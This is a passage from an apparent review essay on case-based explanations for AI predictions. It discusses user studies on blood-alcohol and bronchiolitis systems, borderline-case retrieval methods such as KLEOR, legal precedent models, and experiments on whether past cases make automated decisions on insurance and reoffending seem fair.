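Gates and colleagues published the last three columns as percentages for each of the three groups. Among the people who filled in all the features at once, for example, 58% found the closest case alone more convincing, 15% found the counterexample format more convincing, and the rest tied. The counts above add the groups together. (The percentages correspond to whole people only if the two question-and-answer groups had 33 and 30 members, the reverse of the order in the text.)

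Gates and colleagues calculated what they call preferences by averaging each person's three ratings of each format and counting which average was higher. They didn't ask anyone to choose between formats. Of the 89 people, 50 rated the closest case alone more convincing, while 19 rated the counterexample format more convincing. Dropping counterexamples because of the average across participants would therefore ignore about a fifth of them.

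A lead of 0.30 is equivalent to people giving one extra point to about three explanations in ten. People liked the counterexample less, but they did not reject it, since all four formats averaged between 3.4 and 4.2, above the midpoint of the scale.

Gates and colleagues had predicted that all three fuller formats would beat the closest case alone, but none did. The similarity table and text had no significant advantage over the bare case, although the paper's abstract mentions "some benefit" from such information. Both scored higher than the counterexample format, but that comparison changes two things, because the table and text add help with similarity while the counterexample format adds a second case. Comparing the counterexample format with the closest case alone is fairer to the counterexample, since the second case is the only difference.

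### Controlling for similarity and wrong predictions

Gates and colleagues chose the 12 visits so that some closest cases were very similar to the drinker and others less so, and so that about half the predictions were wrong. To identify the wrong predictions, they took each case out of the store, predicted its result from the remaining cases, and compared the prediction with the recorded result. They did not tell the participants that any predictions were wrong.

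A second analysis controlled for both factors. Whether the prediction was wrong strongly affected ratings of goodness (F = 18.8), convincingness (F = 20.0) and trust (F = 10.5). The F values for format were smaller, at 9.6, 6.0 and 5.6 respectively. How similar the closest case was affected convincingness (F = 9.6) and trust (F = 8.2) but had no significant effect on goodness.

People appear to have given lower ratings when the closest case was less similar and when the prediction was wrong, though Gates and colleagues say they cannot state this definitively. If so, participants noticed something was wrong without being told. A wrong prediction may have contradicted what they knew about drinking. But there were only 12 visits, about six of them with wrong predictions, so one or two unusual visits could have strongly influenced either effect.

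Once the analysis controlled for these factors, the counterexample format scored significantly lower than all three other formats on all three measures. Two of these differences had not been significant without the controls. The closest case alone scored 0.25 points higher than the counterexample format on goodness (0.02 to 0.47), and the version with similarity text scored 0.26 points higher on convincingness (0.02 to 0.51).

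However, the new analysis hardly changed the size of the effect. The other seven leads in the table moved by no more than 0.02 points. We should expect such small changes when researchers spread the formats across the visits, since no format should then get many more wrong predictions than another. Most of the intervals became narrower because the analysis could now attribute some of the variation in ratings to the visits. The new analysis makes it unlikely that the counterexample format did badly because it happened to appear with the worst predictions, but we can't tell from it whether counterexamples lowered ratings more for wrong predictions than for right ones.

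### Whether people were right to trust less

Lower trust is good when the system is wrong. This task has only two possible results, so whenever the closest case leads to a wrong prediction, the counterexample has the right result. Suppose the drinker in the invented example was actually under the limit. The closest case is a man who was over it, but someone who also sees the counterexample, a man who was under it, might realise that the drinker could be like the second man.

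A useful counterexample would therefore lower trust mainly in wrong predictions. We can't tell from the average alone whether this happened. Suppose half of the predictions are wrong and the counterexample lowers trust by 0.26 points on average, as it did here. Each of the three patterns below would produce that average.

| Fall in trust for right predictions | Fall in trust for wrong predictions | Average fall | Effect on the reader |
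|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.26 | Doubts only the wrong predictions |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | Doubts everything a little more |
| 0.52 | 0 | 0.26 | Doubts only the right predictions |

Gates and colleagues don't report separate figures for right and wrong predictions, so their results could fit any of the three patterns. Designers would have reason to worry about the third pattern, whereas the first would be welcome.

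Average trust was above 3.4 for every format, although the program was right on only about half of the visits, no better than a coin toss. People who knew this would have had no reason to trust its future decisions. The counterexample format received the lowest ratings, so it came closest to the level of trust justified by the program's accuracy on these visits. But participants didn't know how accurate the program was, and may have rated this format lower because they generally dislike conflicting evidence.

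The goodness ratings are harder to defend. The question was about information for assessing the system, and on visits where the prediction was wrong, only the counterexample format included a case with the right result. Yet people rated it lower on average. They may have thought the question was about how well the explanation supported the prediction, which would make it much the same as the question about convincingness.

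Participants also never had to accept or reject a prediction, so the experiment did not measure decision accuracy or over-reliance. A format that people rate 0.3 points lower might lead to better, worse or equally good decisions.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) gives an example of how such effects can conflict, although its explanations are about an AI system's answers to problems and contain no past cases. The labels of two formats, E+/− and E+, suggest that the first argues both for and against an answer and the second only for it. Among people who said they knew the answer immediately, the rate of false trust was 28.6% with E+/− and 33.3% with E+, but accuracy was also lower with E+/−, at 61.5% compared with 76.9%. An explanation that makes people more suspicious of wrong answers can therefore also make them reject right ones.

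### The right counterexample

The particular cases that people saw may also explain the low ratings. A nearest unlike neighbour is only the nearest one available, and Warren, Smyth and Keane (2022), in *"Better" Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand*, point out that it may be too far from the query case to explain it well. In their example, a 90 kg woman drank five units in an hour on an empty stomach and was over the limit. A poor counterexample is a man of the same weight who drank four units over three hours on a full stomach and was under the limit. He differs from her in four ways, and any of them could be the reason he was under. A better counterexample is a man who differs from her only in his sex and his full stomach.

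Such close matches can be rare. Among 4,748 blood-alcohol cases, Warren, Smyth and Keane found only 19 with an opposite-outcome match that differed in a single feature, which had to be categorical, such as sex. Gates and colleagues had only 85 cases to search, although their broad categories make exact matches more likely. Their second analysis controlled for how similar the closest case was to the drinker, but not for how similar the counterexample was. If some counterexamples were much less similar than the closest case, people may have been right to think that these counterexamples added little.

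The nearest opposite-outcome case may not be the best choice. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* cites an experiment by Delaney and colleagues (2023) in which people explained a classifier's mistakes by altering the input. Their changes were often larger than the minimum and brought the input closer to a typical member of the other class. For a drinker just over the limit, people might therefore learn more from someone who was clearly sober than from someone just under the limit. Gates and colleagues didn't test such typical cases.

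Another possible cause is the amount of work the counterexample format requires. Readers have to compare the drinker's five feature values with the ten in two past cases, without a table or text that points out the differences.

A single sentence can give the same kind of information with much less effort. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested such sentences with 127 people and a simulated app called SafeLimit, which used a standard formula to decide whether a drinker was over the limit. One group read counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units rather than five. Another read causal explanations, for example that John was over the limit because he drank five units. A third group read only a description of the result.

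Participants first guessed the app's answer for 40 drinkers, and after each guess they saw the correct answer with its explanation. They then guessed the app's answers for 40 new drinkers without help. People who had read counterfactuals were more accurate than those who had read only descriptions, but no more accurate than those who had read causal explanations. The counterfactual group nevertheless trusted its explanations more than the causal group did, and was more satisfied with them.

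So information about the opposite outcome doesn't always reduce trust. Several differences between the two experiments could explain the contrast. A counterfactual sentence identifies one change that would reverse the result, but with a counterexample the reader has to work out which differences matter. The sentence also implies that the app can locate the limit, whereas a real drinker with the opposite result can look like evidence against the prediction. Finally, Warren, Keane and Byrne compared counterfactuals with causal sentences, not with the closest case.

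People in that experiment improved between the two phases almost entirely on the categorical features, sex and stomach fullness. They didn't improve on weight, duration or units of alcohol, which the app gave as numbers. Gates and colleagues presented all five of their features as categories, which people seem to learn from more easily, so difficulty learning from the features is a less likely explanation for the low ratings of the counterexample.

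### Who took part, and what has followed

About 90% of the participants in *Cases are King* had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and about 70% had at least a bachelor's degree. Two thirds could program, including 37% who said they could write AI code. Nearly all (97%) were concerned about how AI systems reach their conclusions. The low ratings for the counterexample are more surprising from this group, because we might expect them to welcome contrary evidence more than most people. But they might be better than others at comparing a drinker with the closest case by themselves, and so have less need of a second case.

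The task was also familiar. Most adults already know that drinking more on an empty stomach raises blood alcohol, so they learn nothing new from a counterexample that illustrates this. Gates and colleagues suggest that experts in a more demanding field might use the counterexample to locate the decision boundary and might rate it higher.

Unlike most modern AI systems, the program also made its prediction from the case it showed. Leake (2022) discusses an argument by Jonathan Dodge that designers should not use case-based explanations for systems that work in any other way. Gates and colleagues are more optimistic. They found no sign that people gave higher ratings after following the search for the closest case, and conclude that a neural network could judge similarity, in a way nobody can inspect, without making the explanation seem worse. Their experiment only weakly supports this, because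 all three versions of the program searched the same 85 simple cases, in which anyone could see the similarities.

*Cases are King* won the best paper award at the 2023 International Conference on Case-Based Reasoning. Indiana University's *Artificial Intelligence/Cognitive Science Report and Reprint Archive*, which records the award, lists other papers by the same research group but no later user study of these formats. Other researchers could repeat the experiment fairly easily because the 85 cases are now online. They would need to ask participants whether they accept each prediction, and to report the answers separately for correct and incorrect predictions.

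## Hospital admissions for bronchiolitis: choosing a case nearer the borderline

Bronchiolitis is a viral infection that can make it hard for young children to breathe, and emergency doctors must decide which of them to admit to hospital. In the mid-2000s, the computer scientist Dónal Doyle and colleagues built a program that recommends admission or discharge and supports its advice with the case of an earlier patient, not necessarily the most similar one. *Comparison of the Evaluations of a Case-Based Reasoning Decision Support Tool* (Walsh, Doyle and colleagues, 2008) reproduces a printout that recommends admitting a child aged 1.2 months. The earlier patient was 1.8 months old and had responded better to treatment, but the hospital had still admitted that child. Older children who are improving usually have less need of a bed, so the hospital had even more reason to admit the younger one.

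Customer E is the equivalent case in the five loan files. The bank had weaker grounds for refusing E than for refusing the applicant, whereas the nearest neighbour, A, owed more than the applicant. E is also nearer the decision boundary, between the applicant and B, who got the loan.

Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues proposed in *Explanation oriented retrieval* (2004) that cases between the query case and the decision boundary are more convincing than the nearest neighbour. Cummins and Bridge took up the idea in *KLEOR* (2006) and described its purpose as justification, which means convincing people that a prediction is correct. A case that does this well may not help people spot an incorrect prediction.

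The argument also works only for readers who know whether each feature makes admission more or less likely, as *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* acknowledges. A parent who doesn't know that younger babies are at greater risk sees two children of different ages and no reason to compare them.

### Scoring cases by hand

Doyle and colleagues replaced the similarity score with a score for how useful a case would be as an explanation. For a query case q and a past case c, the score is

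U(c, q) = Σⱼ wⱼ uⱼ(qⱼ, cⱼ) / Σⱼ wⱼ

if c has the outcome that the system predicts for q, and 0 if it doesn't. The weight of feature j is wⱼ, as before, and uⱼ is a curve that an expert draws for that feature and that outcome. Suppose the system predicts that a drinker is over the limit. The curve for alcohol gives a high score to past drinkers who drank less than this one, since they were less likely to be over the limit and still were. The score falls gently as the difference grows, because a very different drinker makes a poor comparison. It falls steeply for past drinkers who drank more. For a prediction of "under the limit", the curve is the other way round.

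To apply this to the loan files, suppose every feature starts with a score of 1. The score falls by 0.02 for each thousand by which a past customer's income is above the applicant's, and for each percentage point by which their debt is below the applicant's. It falls by 0.20 for each step in the wrong direction.

| Past case | Decision | Income score | Debt score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
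| E | refused | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| A | refused | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| C | refused | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| B and D | granted | – | – | 0 |

E now comes first. A customer identical to the applicant would score 1, which is sensible, because nobody could object to that comparison.

Cummins and Bridge describe an early test in which an expert compared the highest-scoring case with the nearest neighbour for each of nine predictions. The expert preferred the highest-scoring case for eight of them. In the ninth, the nearest neighbour was identical to the query case. This is encouraging, but it is one person's opinion of nine cases.

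The method's main drawback is how much of the expert's time it takes. Five features and two outcomes require ten curves, and a mistake in any of them can lead the method to select the wrong case. The right shape for a curve also varies by subject. For bronchiolitis, experts wanted the curve for a child's age to fall more sharply than the one for alcohol. And because the score is an average, a case can score well overall even when one of its features weakens the explanation. For example, if E were missing from the archive, the bank would show A, and the applicant could object as before.

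### Finding the boundary with the nearest unlike neighbour

Cummins and Bridge developed KLEOR to find the same kind of case without any curves, using only the similarity measure that the system already has. KLEOR first finds a nearby case with the opposite outcome. Cummins and Bridge assume that the boundary lies between that case and the query case, so KLEOR looks between the two for a case with the same outcome as the query. They developed three versions, with the second and third each meant to correct a fault in the one before.

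The first, Sim-Miss, picks the same-outcome case most similar to the nearest unlike neighbour. The loan applicant's nearest unlike neighbour is B. E is 0.14 from B, A is 0.58 and C is 3.13, so Sim-Miss picks E.

This fails when cases with the same outcome lie on both sides of the nearest unlike neighbour. Suppose the bank had also refused a customer F, who earned 45 thousand and owed 37%. F is only 0.10 from B, so Sim-Miss would pick F instead of E. But F earned more than B and owed the same, and the bank gave B the loan, so the bank's refusal of F looks like a mistake or the result of something missing from the file.

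Global-Sim, the second version, accepts only cases that are closer to the applicant than B is. B is 0.50 from the applicant and F is 0.58, so F is excluded and E returns. The weakness is that Global-Sim restricts only the overall distance, so a close match on some features can make up for a value on the wrong side in another.

Attr-Sim therefore checks the features one at a time. It counts the features on which a past case is closer to the applicant than B is, picks the case with the highest count, and breaks ties by similarity to B. The count depends on how far a value is from the applicant's but not in which direction, so a chosen numeric value does not always lie between the applicant's and B's, although Cummins and Bridge write that it does. A's debt of 42% is two points from the applicant's and B's is three points away, so debt is included in A's count even though A's value is not between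 the other two. If neither E nor F were in the archive, all three versions would show A.

When several neighbours vote on the prediction, the nearest case with the other outcome can lie on the side of the query case away from the boundary, which sends the search in the wrong direction. To prevent this, all three versions use an opposite-outcome case only if it is farther from the nearest same-outcome case than the query case is. B passes this test because it is 0.58 from A, while the applicant is 0.22 from A.

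Sometimes no case meets a method's requirements, and the program falls back on the nearest neighbour. Cummins and Bridge measured how often this happened, using data that researchers had collected from 127 people in Dublin pubs one evening in 2005. Across 4,200 test predictions, Sim-Miss fell back 20% of the time, Attr-Sim 24% and Global-Sim 41%. The hand-built score did so only 5% of the time, because it requires only that the case have the same outcome.

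They then asked 30 staff and students in their department which of two cases better convinced them of a prediction. Each person made six comparisons, one for each pair of methods.

| Pair of methods | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim-Miss and hand-built score | 27 | 2 | 1 |
| Attr-Sim and hand-built score | 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Global-Sim and hand-built score | 21 | 6 | 3 |
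| Attr-Sim and Global-Sim | 21 | 7 | 2 |
| Sim-Miss and Global-Sim | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Sim-Miss and Attr-Sim | 14 | 14 | 2 |

The hand-built score did worse than all three versions of KLEOR, which surprised Cummins and Bridge. They acknowledge that its curves may have been wrong for this task. Sixteen of the 30 people had already heard of borderline cases, but the other 14 also preferred KLEOR's case, choosing it 31 times and the hand-built score's case nine times.

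However, all four methods search for borderline cases, so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer a borderline case to the nearest neighbour. It also used only correct predictions, so nobody had to decide whether to believe a wrong one that came with a persuasive case.

Cases with recording errors also tend to lie at the edge of their group, where KLEOR searches, so KLEOR is more likely than an ordinary search to retrieve a file like F. Readers may notice the errors and discount the explanation. Cummins and Bridge saw an epidemiologist do this when explanations relied on values the expert knew to be unreliable.

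Someone shown only a single supporting case also can't tell when the vote was close. Suppose two past drinkers who were over the limit, each with a similarity of 0.40, outvote one who was under it, with a similarity of 0.75. The totals are 0.80 and 0.75, but the person sees only a convincing case for "over". Cummins and Bridge suggest showing cases for both outcomes when the vote is close.

### Three tasks and a hospital

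Doyle, Cunningham and Walsh compared borderline cases with nearest neighbours more directly in 2006. According to Gates and colleagues, people saw recommendations for bronchiolitis, blood alcohol and "e-clinic" tasks. Each came with a past case, a text about its strengths and weaknesses, and a confidence figure. People found the cases useful in all three tasks but favoured the borderline cases only for bronchiolitis.

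Doyle and colleagues thought the difference might be due to complexity, since it is harder to tell which outcome each feature makes more likely in bronchiolitis than in the other tasks. Perhaps people who understand drinking can adjust for small differences, so they gain little from a chosen case. Expertise could also matter, because clinicians at Kern Medical Center in Bakersfield, California, evaluated the bronchiolitis program during the season for the disease, and they would have known why an older child with a better response made a stronger argument. A third possibility is that the curves for blood alcohol were poor, which would be consistent with KLEOR outperforming them. If so, people might still prefer a well-chosen borderline case to the nearest one when judging blood alcohol.

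Adding a counterexample made little difference overall, but people found it useful when they thought the recommendation was wrong. This makes sense, because someone who doubts the advice to admit a child can point to a similar child whom the hospital sent home. But the doubt may be mistaken, and a counterexample could strengthen it as easily as a justified one. The finding is also about perceived usefulness, so it doesn't show that the counterexample improved decisions. The finding may help explain why the counterexample format lowered average ratings in the later blood-alcohol experiment, if most of those participants had no particular doubts about the recommendation.

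Doyle and Cunningham (2006), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, concluded that the explanations made the bronchiolitis program more useful to practitioners. Walsh and colleagues followed this up with 109 patients at Kern. The clinicians who had treated each child rated the printed recommendation, past case and accompanying text, and two specialists in children's emergency medicine rated the same printouts. The treating clinicians received the printout at their next shift so that it couldn't influence their decision. The study therefore measured opinions of the program, not its effect on care.

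Walsh and colleagues measured the raters' agreement with the kappa statistic, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only the agreement expected by chance.

| Raters | Recommendation | Past case | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating clinicians and first specialist | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Treating clinicians and second specialist | 0.53 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
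| The two specialists | 0.56 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

The raters agreed moderately about whether to admit a child, but the two specialists agreed no better than chance about whether the past case was useful. The ratings clustered so much that chance alone would have produced 83% to 87% agreement on the past case, which partly explains the low kappa values. Even so, a designer who relied on one of these specialists would have learned little about the other's view, and the early test with nine predictions relied on a single expert. The treating clinicians also gave consistently higher ratings than the specialists.

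### Shared features that count against the decision

The printout for the 1.2-month-old illustrates a problem that McSherry (2004) set out to solve in *Explaining the Pros and Cons of Conclusions in CBR*. Both children were normally hydrated before treatment, and after it both had blood oxygen above 92% and took fewer than 60 breaths a minute. Much of the similarity that seems to support admission therefore consists of reassuring signs, which are reasons to send both children home.

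McSherry points out that sharing a feature with a past case strengthens a conclusion only if the feature supports that conclusion. We can check whether it does by comparing how common the feature is under each outcome. Suppose that 60% of admitted children had normal hydration, compared with 90% of those sent home. Normal hydration in a new child then multiplies the odds of admission by 60/90, or two thirds, even if a past child who was admitted also had normal hydration.

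His remedy was to list the features that support the conclusion separately from those that oppose it. For the printout, the younger age and the poorer response to treatment would go on one side, and normal hydration, good oxygen and slow breathing on the other. Clinicians can then see what the recommendation depends on and disagree with a particular part of it.

The earlier child had moderate retractions before treatment, meaning the chest pulled inwards with each breath, and the new patient had none. In this respect the hospital had a stronger reason to admit the earlier child, so the comparison is not a fortiori on every feature. Doyle's doctoral thesis, *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, describes a text generator that can point out such weaknesses as well as explain why a case fits.

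Longer lists are harder to read, though. Cummins and Bridge saw an expert struggle to judge cases with 14 features. They considered leaving out the less important features, but worried that people would suspect the system of hiding something.

### Near misses and far misses

Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2021), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming*, studied examples that fall outside a category. A near miss closely resembles a member of the category, while a far miss resembles it much less. The terms come from the AI researcher Patrick Winston, who in 1970 used near misses to teach a program what an arch is.

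Their program starts from a rule that a system has learned, such as "a grandfather is a male parent of a parent". It changes one condition, for example male to female, and searches the known facts for someone who fits the altered rule. For Ian, Kate's grandfather, the nearest miss is Jodie, Kate's grandmother, because only one person in the original explanation has changed. Mat, Ian's grandson, is a farther miss because the direction of the relationship has changed too.

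In an online study, 73 people chose between explanations of two concepts, a grandfather and an arch of building blocks. The four explanations for each concept were the rule, a correct example, a near miss and a far miss. The table gives each explanation's share of all the choices. Each explanation appeared in half of the comparisons, so its share could not exceed 50%.

| Explanation | Grandfather | Arch |
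|---|---|---|
| Rule | 43% | 30% |
| Correct example | 37% | 45% |
| Near miss | 17% | 18% |
| Far miss | 3% | 8% |

People clearly preferred near misses to far misses, but they usually preferred the rule or the correct example to a near miss. In the grandfather task, people chose the far miss so rarely that most of the near miss's wins must have come from comparisons with it. The near miss therefore won no more than about one in eight of its comparisons with the rule or the correct example.

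The same people also rated, from 1 to 5, how well each explanation served a particular purpose. For understanding what is not a grandfather, they gave the near miss 4.30, the far miss 3.67, the rule 2.95 and the correct example 2.62. For understanding why Ian is a grandfather, they gave the near miss 2.49 and the correct example 4.70. With arches, the near miss scored only slightly higher than the far miss for understanding what is not an arch (3.95 against 3.82).

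So people can have a low overall preference for opposite-outcome examples but still rate them highest for a particular use. In the arch task, when people compared pairs of explanations, they most often chose the correct example with the near miss (27% of choices). Rabold and colleagues suggest that near misses could help people avoid false positives, but they collected only preferences and ratings and didn't ask participants to classify anything new. Participants were also learning a category, not judging whether a decision about a person was sound.

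### Precedents that force a decision

Legal scholars have long dealt with both kinds of case, because a lawyer can cite one precedent and the other side can answer with another. Researchers in AI and law have turned this into formal models. In the philosopher John Horty's version, a precedent forces a decision in a new case if the new case is at least as strong for that decision on every feature. If c is a precedent with outcome s, it forces s for q when

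cⱼ ≤ₛ qⱼ for every feature j

where ≤ₛ means "favours s no more strongly than". For a refusal, lower income and higher debt are stronger grounds. E therefore forces the applicant's refusal, because the applicant earned less and owed more. A does not, because A owed more than the applicant. The model requires no weights or distances, only the direction in which each feature points.

The model is too simple to handle features such as blood pressure, which can be too high or too low, and it treats features as independent of each other. New cases also rarely have a precedent that is weaker on every feature, so a system needs some way to justify decisions using imperfect precedents.

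In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, Prakken and Ratsma (2022) use an argument game between a proponent and an opponent of a decision. In their example, a company sues over a stolen trade secret. The defendant bribed an employee, and the company had taken security measures. But the company had disclosed the secret to outsiders, and others could work it out from the product. The system decides for the company.

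The proponent begins with the best precedent for that decision, in which the defendant had obtained the secret by deceiving the company. The opponent can distinguish the precedent by pointing out relevant differences. In the current case, nobody deceived the company, and the product reveals the secret. The proponent replies that bribery is as questionable as deception, and that in the precedent, too, others could have obtained the information elsewhere.

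The opponent can also cite a counterexample, a case with bribery and disclosure that the defendant won. In that case, unlike the new one, the company had taken no security measures. The proponent's formal answer relies on the earlier replies. If we accept that bribery can stand in for deception, and one kind of availability for the other, the first precedent no longer differs from the new case in any relevant way. It then forces the decision, and the counterexample no longer works as an objection. A reader can see from the argument which assumptions the decision depends on and can reject any of them.

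The explanation doesn't describe how the original system reached its decision. The proponent can also always win, because Prakken and Ratsma allow an empty reply, which amounts to claiming that the differences don't matter. The method can therefore produce a winning argument for any prediction, including a wrong one. When the precedents force the opposite decision, the argument does show that the prediction contradicts them.

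Real archives often contain such contradictions. In the loan files, because B was approved, anyone who earns at least 44 thousand and owes at most 37% must be approved too. F meets both conditions, so an archive that contains both B and F is inconsistent. In *An Application of Case-Based reasoning to Decision-Making in Dutch Administrative Law* (2024), Nouwens, Borg and Prakken tested the model on more than 30,000 decisions about whether people were medically fit to drive. They could apply a fortiori reasoning to 15,843 of the decisions, of which only 54.5% were consistent with the rest.

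One program copied the decision of the most similar past case. On 7,630 test cases, it agreed with the human decision 91.8% of the time. A second program did the same unless a precedent forced a single decision, in which case it followed the precedent. It agreed 91.2% of the time. The two programs could differ only in the 2,926 cases where precedents forced a single decision, and in those the first program agreed with the human decision 43 more times than the second. A precedent that seems to settle a decision may therefore be a slightly worse guide than the most similar past case.

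This work includes little evidence from users. Prakken and Ratsma tested their model on datasets and wrote that it still needed studies with people. In informal discussions with Nouwens and colleagues, staff at the Dutch licensing office particularly valued learning about possible inconsistencies in their own decisions. For people who review decisions, this may be more useful than finding an explanation convincing.

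In *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach* (2026), Peters, Bex and Prakken used the argument game to make predictions as well as to explain them. They removed the empty reply, so the proponent could dismiss a weakness only by pointing to more important strengths. The arguments were never more than three steps deep, but some had hundreds of branches. In a dataset about reoffending, the game produced winning arguments for both outcomes in at least 86% of cases. Peters and colleagues say it remains unclear whether experts find such arguments more intuitive than decision trees, and call for a systematic user study.

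## Loans, insurance and reoffending: whether past cases make a decision seem fair

In the blood-alcohol and bronchiolitis experiments, people rated how convincing or useful a past case was. Drivers who pay more for insurance because of a risk score, or defendants who wait for trial in jail because of one, may care more about whether the decision was fair. Past cases did poorly in two experiments on perceived fairness. Jonathan Dodge, a computer scientist who led one of them, later argued that most systems shouldn't use past cases as explanations.

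### Four explanations of Sarah's premium

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, by Reuben Binns and colleagues, participants read about automated decisions on loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. Every decision went against the person in the story, because that is when people are most likely to ask for an explanation.

In one story, a car insurer denies its cheapest rate to Sarah. She is 35, has driven for 17 years and covers 800 miles a month, with 20% of her driving at night. The researchers wrote explanations in four styles.

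| Style | What Sarah learns |
|---|---|
| Input influence | Her age and experience greatly lowered her predicted risk of an accident, while her night trips and mileage raised it |
| Sensitivity | She would have qualified if she had done 10% or less of her driving at night, or driven 700 miles a month or less |
| Demographic | 29% of female drivers qualified, as did 31% of drivers in their thirties |
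| Case-based | A similar customer, Claire, had an accident in the following year |

Claire was 38, had driven for 18 years and covered 850 miles a month, with 25% of her trips at night. Sarah has good reason to object to this comparison. Claire drove farther than Sarah and more often at night, and both raise the predicted risk, so Claire is a close match but not an a fortiori case. Sarah also learns only that Claire had an accident, which may have been bad luck, and not whether Claire qualified for the cheapest rate.

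Participants rated on a five-point scale whether they understood the process, whether the factors were appropriate, whether the process was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome. Ratings of fairness and deservedness were closely correlated (0.69). Ratings of understanding and fairness were less so (0.40), so people can feel that they understand a decision and still find it unfair.

### Seeing one style or several

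The larger of two online experiments had 325 participants in five groups of 65. Each person judged 12 stories. In four of the groups, each person saw the same style of explanation throughout, and the fifth group saw no explanations. The style significantly affected only whether people thought the factors were appropriate and, for loans, whether they thought the process was fair.

In the other experiment, 65 people read about several lenders or insurers turning down the same person, each using a different style of explanation. Style now affected ratings of the process and the factors for both loans and insurance. For loans, it also affected whether people thought the outcome was deserved. The F value for the fairness of the loan process was 7.52, compared with 2.71 when each person saw only one style. The case-based style scored consistently lower than the sensitivity style on these measures,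 and sometimes lower than the other two.

A larger sample can't explain the change, because each style had 65 raters in both experiments. Binns and colleagues suggest that people who see the same style repeatedly get used to it and concentrate on the facts of each story. People may also have firm views about which facts an insurer should use, and those facts were the same in every style. But if one insurer tells Sarah that driving less at night would have got her the cheapest rate, she will notice when another mentions only Claire and doesn't say what would have got Sarah that rate.

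People also saw every format in Ahn and colleagues' survey, so the same contrast may have lowered the rankings of past cases there. Outside experiments, someone who applies to several lenders could well see different styles of explanation and compare them too.

In an earlier laboratory study, 19 people talked through similar stories, and their comments suggest what bothered them about past cases. One said that nobody knew why John had failed to repay his loan, and that he might have become terminally ill. Another pointed out that Joel's poor performance after a promotion did not mean that Jing would also perform badly, and assumed that the system must have looked at "more than just John". Participants commented more favourably on the sensitivity style, because it showed what the person could do differently.

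All these participants judged what happened to fictional characters, and the explanations differed in length as well as style. We therefore can't tell from the ratings how a real customer would respond to a past case, or which part of the text would matter most.

### Ten people identical to Iliana

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested the same four styles, but generated the explanations automatically from a real model. The model predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, using data from Broward County, Florida. Researchers often use these data to study COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants for judges. ProPublica had reported that COMPAS frequently overestimated the risk for African American defendants.

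The 160 participants, all in the United States, each judged six defendants. For each defendant, they made their own prediction, saw the model's prediction with an explanation, and then rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the software had made its prediction. Each person saw only one style of explanation. Half saw predictions from a model trained on the original data, and half from a model trained on data that the researchers had adjusted to reduce racial bias. For two of each person's six defendants, changing the defendant's race would have changed the original model's prediction.

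For the case-based style, the program searched the training data for people identical to the defendant and reported how many had the predicted outcome. If it found none, it described the single nearest neighbour instead. *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation* (Dodge, 2022) gives an example where the data contained "10 individuals identical to Iliana; 6 of them reoffended (60%)".

"Identical" people matched only on the five features the model used: race, age, number of earlier convictions, whether the charge was a felony, and whether they had juvenile convictions. With two racial groups, five age bands, five conviction bands and two options for each of the others, there are 200 possible combinations. The training data covered 4,222 people, or about 21 per combination on average. Two people with the same combination could still differ in their work, families and the crime itself. One participant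 asked whether anyone is "really identical if more things considered".

Six reoffenders out of ten is also weak support for a prediction. If people like Iliana had an even chance of reoffending, at least six in a group of ten would still reoffend 38% of the time. Participants seem to have sensed this. One complained that the program had compared a defendant with "only 22 other identical individuals", of whom little more than half had reoffended. Others said the explanation included too little about how the program reached its prediction, though some thought it fair to compare people with similar histories.

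Dodge and colleagues conclude that people judged the case-based style least fair, but the statistical evidence is thin. The differences appeared only after they controlled for people's existing views on machine learning and on the use of race. Even then, the case-based style's lower fairness ratings were only marginally significant compared with the input-influence style (p = 0.06) and the demographic style (p = 0.08). Dodge later described past cases as "the worst of the bunch" in this experiment, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

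The researchers also found a problem that doesn't depend on ratings. For 16% of the defendants in the test data, fewer than half of the identical people had the outcome that the model predicted. That is about 170 of 1,056 people. A defendant might learn that the program expected a new crime even though only four of ten identical people had committed one. For 24% of the test data, the share was between 45% and 55%, which the researchers considered too little to justify the prediction. (The two groups overlap, so we can't add them together.)

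These contradictions arise because the model is a logistic regression. It learns one weight for each feature category from all 4,222 people and adds up the weights that apply to the defendant, rather than counting the outcomes of identical people. If young people and people with earlier convictions both reoffend more often across the dataset, the model can predict that a young person with many convictions will reoffend, even if most of the few people with that combination did not.

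### Dodge's objections and Leake's replies

Dodge's 2022 paper makes four objections to case-based explanation. The computer scientist David Leake replied to each in the same year.

Dodge first argues that people seem to dislike past cases, citing the two fairness experiments as his main evidence. In reply, Leake (2022), in *Case-Based Explanation*, cites experiments that favoured past cases, including those on blood alcohol and bronchiolitis, and notes that the effect in the insurance experiment appeared mainly when people could compare styles. Neither side has much evidence. Dodge cites a survey of 1,102 papers on explanation by example, fewer than five of which had adequately tested with users whether cases made a model easier to interpret.

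Leake's stronger argument is that car insurance was a poor test. Similar drivers can have very different luck, so people were right to doubt that they could learn much about Sarah from Claire's accident. In Leake's view, past cases are suitable explanations only where similar problems have similar solutions, as in valuing property. The archive must also contain enough good cases, and people need some assurance that it does.

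This condition could rule out many of the decisions that people most want explained, since loan defaults and new crimes also depend partly on chance. But it matters whether the explanation reports what happened to people in past cases or what the system decided about them. Similar drivers may have different accident records, but an insurer's system will usually offer them similar rates. If Sarah had learned that Claire didn't qualify for the cheapest rate either, she would at least have had evidence of consistent treatment.

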